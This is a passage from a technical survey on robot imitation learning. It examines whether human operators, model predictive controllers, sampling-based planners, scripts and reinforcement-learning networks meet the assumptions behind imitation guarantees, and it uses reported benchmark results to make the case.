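The worse pair was the most consistent by this measure, yet its recordings produced the worst policy. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators used several strategies, such as grasping different parts of the nut instead of its handle. They suspect that the measure misses such differences because it compares single actions. Two demonstrations with different grasps soon pass through different states, and the actions within each group of nearby states look consistent. A low variance is therefore weak evidence that a person is deterministic.

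State diversity did not predict success either. Demonstration length is the only measure in the table that orders the four groups correctly.

### Smooth movements and smooth policies

Less skilled operators take longer, so any score that grows with a demonstration's length will appear to measure skill. *Learning from the Best* (2026) proposes choosing demonstrations by how smooth their movements are, on the grounds that skilled movement is smooth. One of its two scores, *spectral arc length*, measures how irregular the frequency spectrum of the hand's speed is.

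Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested this score on the Robomimic data. Given one random Can demonstration from the better pair and one from the worse pair, the score ranks them correctly 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95.7 per cent for length alone. Among 40 demonstrations of similar length, the score's accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent, which is not clearly better than chance. A simpler measure, the average rate at which acceleration changes (*jerk*), reached 89.6 per cent in the same group. Only seven of those 40 demonstrations came from the worse pair, but the same pattern appeared on Square.

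The operators may therefore differ in smoothness as well as speed. However, these scores measure smoothness over *time*, while the theorems require actions to change smoothly with the *state*. A person who always moves in smooth curves may still pass an obstacle on the left from one state and on the right from a nearly identical one. Checking the theorems' assumption would require comparing actions across demonstrations to see whether the difference shrinks as the states get closer.

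### How well quality scores predict success

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, tested demonstrations from people with no particular skill at controlling robots. Fifteen users recorded 300 demonstrations each of Can and Square. When the learner saw exact positions, policies trained on all the data succeeded 31 and 44 per cent of the time. After the researchers discarded the half that scored worst on their metric, success rose to 86 and 79 per cent. The same filter helped much less on the Robomimic data, where success was already 91 and 87 per cent.

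The researchers also asked five older adults, four of them known to be between 79 and 86, to teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt a pretrained policy. The adapted policies succeeded 15 per cent of the time on average with all the demonstrations, and 38 per cent after the researchers discarded the worst 40 per cent. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the results for individual participants are rough, but success rose for all five.

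Sojib and colleagues attribute this to the removal of jerky movements, because their score adds up the power of the hand's position signal over all frequencies. But by Parseval's theorem, that total depends only on the sum of the squared positions and the number of samples, so shuffling the positions would not change it. A slow demonstration, however smooth, gets a worse score than a fast one along the same path unless the score is also corrected for length. The filter therefore probably works largely by removing long demonstrations. This can still be useful, since long demonstrations are likely to contain more pauses and repeated attempts.

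A score by Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, is closer to the theory. It estimates the mutual information between states S and actions A,

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S),$$

where the entropy H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall and H(A | S) how uncertain they remain once the state is known. With finitely many actions, H(A | S) is zero exactly when the expert is deterministic. The first term prevents a demonstrator who always does the same thing from getting a high score. Filtering by this score improved policies on Robomimic by 5 to 10 per cent. In the microwave study it raised average success from 15 to 27 per cent.

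A score can identify flawed demonstrations without improving the policy. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, compared seven scores and found a rank correlation of −0.14 between how well they detected flawed demonstrations and how well the resulting policies performed. This evidence is weak because a script generated the demonstrations and 64 of the 80 were flawed. Each score was used to select 60 for training, so even perfect detection would have kept 44 flawed ones.

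Bassi's training experiments are more informative, although they also used machine-generated data. They included 3,900 equal-length attempts at the Can task, of which 18 per cent succeeded. A policy trained on the half selected by the other score from *Learning from the Best* succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a policy trained on a random half. The score penalises movements that depart from a smooth curve. In the attempts Bassi examined, successful grasps involved large departures, whereas in failed attempts the robot often just hovered, so the score favoured failures. Selecting by jerk made no clear difference to one type of policy but raised the success rate of a diffusion policy from 11.6 to 21.2 per cent.

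The right selection of demonstrations also depends on the task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that discarding some of the mixed operators' demonstrations improved policies for passing the hammer, but discarding almost any demonstration of Square made policies for that task worse. For lifting a cube, about 15 per cent of the data was enough. No single score yet separates good human experts from bad ones in general.

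### Acting on the present state alone

Mandlekar and colleagues' comparison of cloning with and without memory also gives evidence on whether people are Markovian. On the hammer task, memory raised success from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent with the proficient operator's data. On the Can and cube-lifting tasks, it added only 4 to 5 percentage points when the demonstrations came from networks trained by reinforcement learning, which have no hidden plans or reaction delays.

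This agrees with the result of Zeng and colleagues that human and Markovian experts favour different execution horizons, but it doesn't measure human memory directly. The gain on the proficient operator's Can data was only about 5 points, because plain cloning already succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time. The learner's standard inputs also left out the arm's velocity, which a network with memory can infer from successive positions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering velocity rather than from capturing the operator's memory. On tool-hang, giving the learner memory lowered success from 29.3 to 19.3 per cent when it saw exact positions, but raised it from 20.0 to 67.3 per cent when it saw camera images.

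Such comparisons also can't separate pauses, commitment to a plan and reaction delay. Each would leave a different trace in the recordings:

- **Pauses.** A Markovian expert would be equally likely to end a pause at every decision, so very short pauses would be the most common. If a person's pauses cluster around half a second instead, the person is keeping track of time or waiting for something the recording doesn't show.
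- **Commitment to a plan.** If an earlier choice still helps predict the next action once the current state is known, the person is following a plan or reacting to something unrecorded.
- **Reaction delay.** If an older observation predicts the action better than the current one, the person may be reacting late. The half-second delay that Lazzati and colleagues found may partly reflect this, but also pauses and plans.

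Information the camera misses has a similar effect. A person standing next to the robot may see an object that the robot's arm hides from the camera. Hejna and colleagues point out that H(A | S) is at least as large as I(A;Z | S), the information the hidden variable Z provides about the action. In the brake-light example, where the light is on 20 per cent of the time, H(A | S) is at least 0.72 bits.

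The number and position of the cameras can therefore determine whether a person looks Markovian. On a real arm moving a can, Mandlekar and colleagues measured 73.3 per cent success with a wrist camera and 43.3 per cent without it, in 30 trials each. In simulation, removing the wrist cameras lowered success by a relative 43 per cent on the hammer task but only 9 per cent on Square. These drops don't prove that the operators relied on information missing from the remaining camera's view, because the wrist camera also shows the gripper in more detail.

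### One expert or several

Most large datasets combine the work of many people. One can treat these people as a single expert who picks an operator at random at the start of each episode and acts as that person throughout. This expert is random and has a memory, even if every operator is deterministic and Markovian. The log-loss guarantee for random experts can still apply if the policy class contains this combined expert, which generally requires a learner with memory. But the learner is then compared with the average operator, not the best one.

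Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, aim to learn from the better behaviour in such data without knowing who is skilled. They assume that all demonstrators draw on the same two sources of behaviour, an optimal policy and a suboptimal one, and differ only in how often they use each. If d\* and d_sub are the distributions of states and actions under the two policies, the data of demonstrator i follow

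$$d_i(x,a)=\alpha_i\,d^\star(x,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,d^{\text{sub}}(x,a),$$

where α_i is the demonstrator's unknown expertise.

The method trains a network to predict who produced each recorded action. Suppose Anna has an expertise of 0.9 and Ben 0.3, and each contributes the same amount of data. An action that only the optimal policy would take comes from Anna with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. An action that only the suboptimal policy would take comes from her with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent. The predictions therefore contain information about which actions are good. The algorithm alternates between estimating the quality of the actions and the expertise of the demonstrators, then uses the quality estimates as rewards while the learner practises.

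You can't tell from the data alone which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping them and giving Anna an expertise of 0.1 and Ben 0.7 would produce the same recordings. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about at least one example. In simulated control tasks, their learner did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations, even when every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15.

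It is less clear whether people fit this model. Suppose Anna always grasps a nut from the left and Ben always grasps it from the right, and both work equally well. A network can easily distinguish the two, but under Pan and colleagues' model the difference would count as one of quality. The varied grasps that Belkhale and colleagues observed suggest that operators differ in style as well as skill. If researchers record who gave each demonstration, they can at least check this by training a separate policy for each person and comparing the policies' actions in the same states.

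### Whether small errors die out

Many guarantees for continuous actions assume that the effects of small errors fade. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Aryan Goyal tests this assumption one state at a time in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Four come from Robomimic and four from RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. The other four come from MimicGen, a program that adapts segments of human demonstrations to new object positions.

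The open-loop version of the test has four steps:

1. Put the simulator in a recorded state and replay the demonstrator's next actions.
2. Start again from the same state, but add random noise to the first action. The noise is about as large as a trained policy's typical error.
3. Measure the distance between the two runs after each step j, and fit the line log(distance) ≈ α + λj. The slope λ is the *growth rate*.
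4. Repeat this with other random disturbances and average the growth rates.

A growth rate of 0.03 means the distance grows by about 3 per cent per step and doubles in 23 steps. A state counts as *contracting* if its average rate is negative and *expanding* if it is positive, provided the rate is large enough in magnitude and its sign is statistically clear. All other states are *unresolved*.

The table gives the range across each benchmark's four tasks, as a percentage of the tested demonstration states. The fit covers either 24 steps or only the first 8 of the same runs.

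| Benchmark | Steps fitted | Contracting | Unresolved | Expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic | 24 | 0.0–2.9 | 67.4–82.0 | 15.1–31.3 |
| Robomimic | 8 | 0.0–1.5 | 30.3–38.0 | 60.6–69.7 |
| MimicGen | 24 | 0.3–5.5 | 68.6–81.7 | 18.0–29.8 |
| MimicGen | 8 | 0.4–6.2 | 25.1–53.7 | 40.1–74.5 |
| RoboCasa | 24 | 0.1–2.5 | 92.3–95.6 | 3.2–6.7 |
| RoboCasa | 8 | 0.8–3.4 | 14.2–23.3 | 74.4–84.7 |

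Contracting states are rare for both windows. The share of expanding states depends heavily on the window, because the two runs usually separate quickly at first and then stay about the same distance apart. Most states are unresolved over 24 steps because their growth rate is small, not because the measurement is too noisy.

The shares also depend on the threshold for a large rate. Goyal defines it as the rate at which the distance would double or halve over the window, which is 0.029 for 24 steps. But the published figures suggest a stricter threshold. In the cube-lifting task, a quarter of all rates exceed 0.035, yet only 22 per cent of states passed the threshold. A fixed threshold of about 0.043 would fit the figures for both windows. It requires the distance to grow 2.8-fold over 24 steps, but only 1.4-fold over 8. Using the stated rule would probably increase the share of expanding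 states over 24 steps and reduce it over 8.

The robot's command format may explain why the runs stay apart. Robomimic's default commands move the arm relative to its current position. If a disturbance shifts the arm by a centimetre, replaying these commands moves it along a parallel path a centimetre away. Commands that specify a target position would tend to pull it back. Relative commands therefore make it less likely that the system has the open-loop stability that the theorem on action chunking requires, although contact with objects also affects how errors grow.

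The closed-loop version of the test lets a trained policy choose a new action at every step, in both the disturbed and the undisturbed run. Both runs use the same random numbers so that the policy's randomness doesn't drive them apart. Goyal ran this version on the ten tasks and found that only 3 to 88 states per task were contracting, while hundreds were unresolved or expanding. Replanning often kept the distance between the runs from clearly growing, but it almost never turned an expanding state into a contracting one.

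#### The person's own ability to recover

These results concern the robot, the task and the learned policy, but the theorems on derivative matching and noise injection require the *expert* to bring the system back after a disturbance. Goyal assumes that people do this because they see errors and correct them. To measure it, researchers would have to disturb the arm during teleoperation and record how quickly the operator corrects the displacement.

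People can't recover from errors in every task. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, asked operators to carry a plate of loose tomatoes, stand a marker upright after passing it between two grippers, and pour wine with a robotic hand. Operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts at each task. Most benchmarks leave such tasks out, partly because their designers prefer tasks that are easy to demonstrate. Robomimic and similar datasets may therefore overstate how well people recover from errors.

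Song and colleagues raised the operators' success to between 70 and 90 per cent with a program that limits dangerous commands, such as tilting the plate too far. The learner trains on the modified commands, so the expert is the person and the program together. Such help can improve demonstrations even when all of them succeed. In an experiment on meshing gears, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares policies trained on equal numbers of successful demonstrations. The policy trained on data from assisted operators grasped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in 9, while the policy trained on data from unassisted operators grasped it in 6 and never inserted it.

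### Checking a human dataset

| Assumption | How to check it on a dataset | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Compare whole movements from similar starting states, not just single actions | Usually violated, especially when several operators contribute |
| Lipschitz or smooth | Test whether actions become more alike as states get closer | Little direct evidence; mixed strategies suggest jumps |
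| Markovian | Test whether past observations and actions improve prediction; examine the lengths of pauses | Often violated, but memory is hard to separate from missing inputs |
| No hidden information | List what the operator could see; add or remove sensors and compare policies | Depends on the cameras; can matter a great deal |
| A single expert | Record who gave each demonstration and compare their actions | Operators differ in both skill and strategy |
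| Realizable | Give the learner memory or a richer output and see whether success rises | Simple policies without memory are often inadequate |
| Broad coverage | Compare the states that trained policies reach with those in the recordings | Varies; diverse states alone don't predict success |
| Expert stabilises the system | Disturb the system during demonstrations and time the recovery | Rarely measured; skilled operators fail at some delicate tasks |
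| System stable without feedback | Disturb one action, replay the rest and fit the growth rate | Not a property of the person; clearly contracting states are rare in simulated manipulation |

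## Planners, controllers and trained networks as experts

Many demonstrations come from programs. A program can record far more episodes than a person can, and we can read its code to see how it chooses each action. But imitation guarantees depend on how the action varies with the state the learner sees, and even a short program can make this relation abrupt, random or dependent on hidden variables.

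### Why an optimal controller has kinks

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans several actions ahead using a model of the system, executes the first one, and plans again from the new state. In the standard case, the model is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the states and actions have linear limits, such as a maximum wheel angle.

If the best plan reaches none of the limits, its first action is a fixed matrix times the state. If it reaches some of them, those limits become equations, and the best plan that satisfies them is linear in the state, plus a constant. Each combination of binding limits has its own formula, so the state space splits into regions. Where two regions meet, their formulas give the same action but usually have different slopes.

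Such an expert is deterministic and Lipschitz, and usually stabilises the system, but it isn't smooth. In *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) describe a controller that has 261 regions even though it steers only the position and velocity of a single object and plans only ten steps ahead. They warn that a learner can become unstable if it fails to reproduce a transition between two regions.

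Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* that smoothing a kink requires a minimum amount of curvature. If the slope jumps by J, any smooth function that stays within a small distance ε of the original must have a second derivative of at least J²/(144ε) somewhere. Halving ε doubles this minimum.

### Rounding off the kinks with a barrier

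Both papers replace the hard limits with a *logarithmic barrier*. For each limit, the controller adds −η log(r) to its cost, where r is the remaining distance to the limit and η sets the strength of the barrier. This term grows without bound as r approaches zero, so the controller starts to moderate its actions before it reaches the limit. A small correction keeps the action at zero when the system is at the target.

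Pfrommer and colleagues use a one-dimensional system to illustrate the problem. The next position is y = 2x + u, so any displacement doubles without control. The action u must lie between −1 and 1, and the expert chooses −2x, cut off at these limits. Its slope jumps from −2 to 0 at x = 0.5. This is also the MPC solution if the controller plans one step ahead, minimises y² and keeps the position between −1 and 1. The barrier version minimises

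$$\tfrac12\,y^2-\eta\left[\log(1-u^2)+\log(1-y^2)\right].$$

The other way to smooth the expert is to average its action over random shifts of the position. The table compares the two methods, with the noise level chosen so that both have the same error at the kink.

| Position x | Exact action | Barrier, η = 0.01 | Noise with standard deviation 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.487 | −0.498 |
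| 0.5 | −1 | −0.904 | −0.904 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −0.981 | −0.998 |

At the kink, the barrier's error is about √η, or 0.1. The slope there is −0.97, roughly halfway between the slopes of the two pieces. The second derivative is about 10 for the barrier and 7 for the noise, so at this level of smoothing the noise gives slightly lower error and curvature.

The barrier controller's advantage appears with heavier smoothing. At the target, the noise-averaged controller's slope is −2 times the probability that a shifted position stays between −0.5 and 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.8, this probability is 47 per cent, so each step multiplies a small displacement by 1.06, and the expert no longer stabilises the system. The barrier controller multiplies a small displacement by 4η/(1 + 4η), which is below 1 for every η. It also works far from the target, because the two barrier terms balance at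 the action that would leave the position unchanged, and the y² term then moves the position closer.

This depends on the barrier for the position. With a barrier for the action alone, the factor would be 4η/(1 + 2η), and the controller would lose stability at η = 0.5. So stability isn't guaranteed. Pfrommer and colleagues assume it, citing earlier work that shows it holds for suitable costs and limits.

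### What the smooth expert guarantees

For linear systems in general, Pfrommer and colleagues prove three bounds. The barrier changes the planned actions by at most order √η. The slope of the smoothed controller is a weighted average of slopes from the exact solution's formulas, so its Lipschitz constant has a limit that doesn't depend on η. Finally, the second derivative is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta+d^2}-d},$$

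where d is the distance between the best plan with the limits and the best plan without them. At the kink in the example, d is 0 and the bound is 1/√η. Further into the region where the limit binds, the bound can be very loose. At x = 0.75, d is 0.5 and the bound is about 100, ignoring constants, while the true second derivative is about 0.5.

With these bounds, the expert satisfies the smoothness condition of Taylor series imitation learning, in which the learner matches the expert's slopes as well as its actions. A formula gives the barrier controller's slopes, so they are available for training. Among other conditions, the action error must be below 1/(16γ²M), where γ is the largest deviation in state per unit of disturbance and M is the bound on the second derivative. For γ = M = 10, the limit is about 0.00006. At the kink, M scales with 1/√η, so raising η a hundredfold reduces M by a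 factor of ten and allows errors ten times as large.

The weak point is γ, which Pfrommer and colleagues derive from ordinary stability using a general argument in which γ can grow exponentially with episode length. For the controller with 261 regions, that argument allows γ to exceed 10¹¹ after 20 decisions. The real γ may be far smaller, but showing this would take separate work.

In experiments with the same controller, networks trained on 20 or 50 runs of 20 decisions each had lower imitation error when the expert was smoothed with the barrier than with random noise, at every level of smoothness. With heavy smoothing, copies of the noise-smoothed expert became unstable, while the barrier expert became easier to imitate. However, these errors are measured against the smoothed expert, so they don't include any performance lost by smoothing the exact controller.

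Noise smoothing also requires the program to solve the planning problem again for every random shift, and the averaged action may violate limits on the state.

### Measuring what a steering error costs

An MPC expert can also measure how bad a wrong action is. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace the steering controller of a small vehicle on an indoor track. They insert the network's steering angle as the first action of the expert's plan, let the expert optimise the rest, and measure how much the planned cost rises. This increase, the *exact Q-gap*, is what the recoverability constant limits, computed here over a ten-step plan.

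They combined this measure with the ordinary imitation loss and a stability condition on the learner. The condition requires that some quadratic function of the vehicle's tracking errors decrease at every step under the network's control. It uses a linear model of the vehicle and assumes that bends in the road are already compensated for. When they applied DAgger, they let a policy drive only if it met this condition.

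| Controller | Steering error (degrees) | Exact Q-gap | Distance from path (cm) | Steering change per decision (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC expert | – | – | 4.15 | 6.41 |
| Cloning | 3.21 | 0.0216 | 5.65 | 0.61 |
| Cloning with DAgger | 1.82 | 0.0097 | 4.66 | 1.06 |
| Combined method with DAgger | 2.31 | 0.0165 | 3.88 | 2.00 |

The combined method followed the path best, and was slightly closer to it than the expert, although a different policy best matched the expert's steering and had the smallest Q-gap. These differences in distance from the path are only a few millimetres, so they may not hold on other tracks. The stability condition doesn't explain them, because the cloned policy also met it.

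A programmed expert can be irregular. The last column shows that the MPC expert changed its steering ten times as much from one decision to the next as its clone did. This measures change over time, not over states, but such jumps are hard to copy if their causes are missing from the learner's inputs. Some were missing here, because the expert planned with the rates of change of the vehicle's position and heading errors and with ten upcoming values of the road's curvature, while the network received neither rate and only four of the curvature values.

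### Planners that find a different path each time

When a task has many obstacles or changing contacts, engineers often use a *sampling-based planner*, commonly a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). An RRT repeatedly picks a random subgoal, finds the nearest configuration already in the tree, and adds a short movement from there towards the subgoal. Once a branch reaches the goal, the planner returns the path from the root.

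The random subgoals help the planner get around obstacles, but two runs from the same start can return very different paths, so to an imitation learner this expert is highly random. The planner also has a hidden plan, because it generates the tree before moving and then follows one path through it.

*Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which two robot arms turn a large cylinder by 180 degrees. The arms reach their joint limits partway, so they must let go and regrasp the cylinder. The RRT planner could regrasp at almost any time and sometimes moved the cylinder away from its goal. During much of the task, the chance of a regrasp in a given interval was close to 50 per cent.

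The researchers compared it with a greedy planner that always moves the cylinder directly towards the goal and picks a new random grasp only when an arm reaches a joint limit. They trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each planner's data and tested it from 100 random starting positions.

| Demonstrations | Success with RRT data (%) | Success with greedy data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 99 |
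| 500 | 63 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 84 | 100 |

One hundred consistent demonstrations trained a better policy than 5,000 from the RRT planner, even though the RRT data covered slightly more states. The drop from 88 to 84 per cent could be due to chance, but the lack of improvement suggests that the RRT data had some problem besides scarcity. The problem may have been hidden plans, since the policy received only three past states, or longer, more meandering paths. The experiment changed these together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

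#### Consistency at the expense of coverage

Greedy planning fails on harder tasks, such as turning a cube to any orientation within a 16-joint robotic hand. For this, Zhu and colleagues used a planner with a fixed map of 24 standard orientations connected by three precomputed movements. The planner takes a shortest route through the map. Different routes remain possible, but each movement looks much the same every time.

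The final turn to the requested orientation varies much more, so they recorded 5,000 additional demonstrations of it and trained a separate policy for it. Together, the two policies succeeded in 68 per cent of simulated attempts with arbitrary goals and in 15 of 24 attempts on a real hand. The policies most often failed when the cube landed in a configuration missing from the recordings. The expert's fixed movements were easy to learn but gave the policies little information about how to recover from a slip.

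The way the researchers recorded the plans may have narrowed the data further. Because the planner simplifies contact physics, they replayed each plan in a more accurate simulator. The object would have drifted far off course if they had replayed a whole plan at once, so they split each plan into segments, put the system back on the planned path before each one, and treated each segment as a separate demonstration.

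### Scripts with stages and timers

A scripted controller can be deterministic and still appear random to the learner. Suppose a route through a maze crosses the same junction twice, first heading north and later heading east. A controller that counts waypoints turns correctly each time, but a learner that sees only the position finds two different actions in the same state.

In the maze tasks of the *D4RL* benchmark (2020), the expert consists of a planner that generates a list of waypoints and a controller that heads for the next waypoint once it is close enough to the current one. Because the controller remembers which waypoints it has reached, the data are non-Markovian.

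A programmer can avoid this by computing the stage from the visible state, for example from whether the gripper is closed and how high the object is. Zeng and colleagues did this for their Markovian expert in the furniture task. Their script reads the current and previous states, so it is Markovian for a learner that sees two frames but may not be for one that sees only one.

*OGBench* (2024) provides two versions of its manipulation data. The "play" scripts follow a plan without feedback, with noise that persists over time. The "noisy" scripts react to the current state and add larger, independent noise at each step. Most methods did about equally well on both, but GCIQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, solved a one-cube task almost perfectly with the noisy data and struggled with the play data. The noisy data also cover more states, so the play scripts' dependence on earlier steps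 may not be the only cause.

#### Scripts designed to resemble people

Scripts that are too regular can hide problems that occur with human data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, therefore built scripts with some of the irregularities of human demonstrators. For each episode, a script picks random waypoints, grasps, speeds and strategies, then joins the waypoints with curves that keep its movements smooth in time. It sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. The learner does not see the plan the script chose.

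On two of these tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose chunks of 25 actions worked well. The training data came from a continuous stream of new episodes, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the failure. When the script instead drew a new plan at every step, which removes its memory, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. Park and Levine conclude that both memory and compounding error may contribute.

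Giving the policy the previous 24 states didn't solve the problem either. The policy fitted the data better but succeeded less often, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that longer memory helped. The two studies used different tasks, inputs and network designs, so it is unclear why their results differ. But even with enough data and a longer history, a policy evidently can't always imitate an expert with a hidden plan.

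### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no hidden stages, but it often samples its actions randomly. For a continuous action, it typically outputs a mean and a standard deviation, then draws the action from the distribution they define. The randomness helps it explore during training. When researchers use the network as an expert, they can choose whether to execute the mean or the sampled action, and which of the two to record.

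| Executed | Recorded | Expert for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Deterministic |
| Random draw | The same draw | Random |
| Random draw | Mean | Deterministic, with noise injection |

Suppose the expert's wheel angle has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. From 100 recorded draws in nearly the same state, the learner can estimate the mean only to within about 0.2 degrees. If the expert outputs the mean itself, one recording gives it exactly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) also proves the faster rate for deterministic experts when the sets of states and actions are finite.

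*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes cloning from the broader practice of *policy distillation*, where the learner can train on the teacher's output, such as the mean and standard deviation, including in states the teacher never visited. Distillation therefore avoids the sampling error even if the learner is meant to reproduce the teacher's randomness.

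Executing an expert's mean action instead of sampling can change how well the expert performs. A robot stuck against a wall may free itself with a random movement that the mean action would never produce. Researchers should measure the return of the deterministic version before using it as the standard for the learner.

Recording the mean doesn't make the network smooth. Park and Levine found that the scripted and trained experts in earlier benchmarks often used the largest or smallest allowed action. Clipping the network's output at those limits gives the policy the same kind of kink as the saturated controller. A policy that switches from one extreme to the other between nearby states also has a large Lipschitz constant.

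Such properties are hard to control when training a network. Zhu and colleagues point out that rewarding the network for acting less randomly can reduce its exploration and make it worse at the task. An engineer can change a planner's sampling rule directly.

### Asking a program about new states

Programs can answer far more queries than people can. Park and Levine's simulator generates up to 200,000 decisions per second on one graphics processor, or more than an hour of robot time at 50 decisions per second. They used queries to explain why policies trained on differently scaled versions of the same inputs had almost identical training errors but very different success rates. They queried the script for an action in each state the learned policies reached. The policies' error relative to the script's actions in these states predicted success better than their error on held-out demonstrations.

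But some programs have no answer in certain states. In the one-dimensional example, an object beyond position 1 can't get back within the limits in one step, so the planning problem has no solution. Vu and colleagues avoided this by letting their expert exceed the limits on the vehicle's state with a large penalty, while keeping the steering limits strict. The planner for the robotic hand can't find a solution from every configuration, which is why Zhu and colleagues considered DAgger difficult to apply.

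A staged script's answer also depends on whether it replans when queried. Park and Levine's script draws a new plan for each query. If the learner is halfway around the left side of an object, the new plan may go around the right. That is a valid way to finish the task, but the expert would have kept going left under its original plan. A learner trained on such answers imitates an expert that draws a new plan at every step. To give the original expert's answer, the script would have to keep the old plan and have a rule for resuming it from the learner's state.
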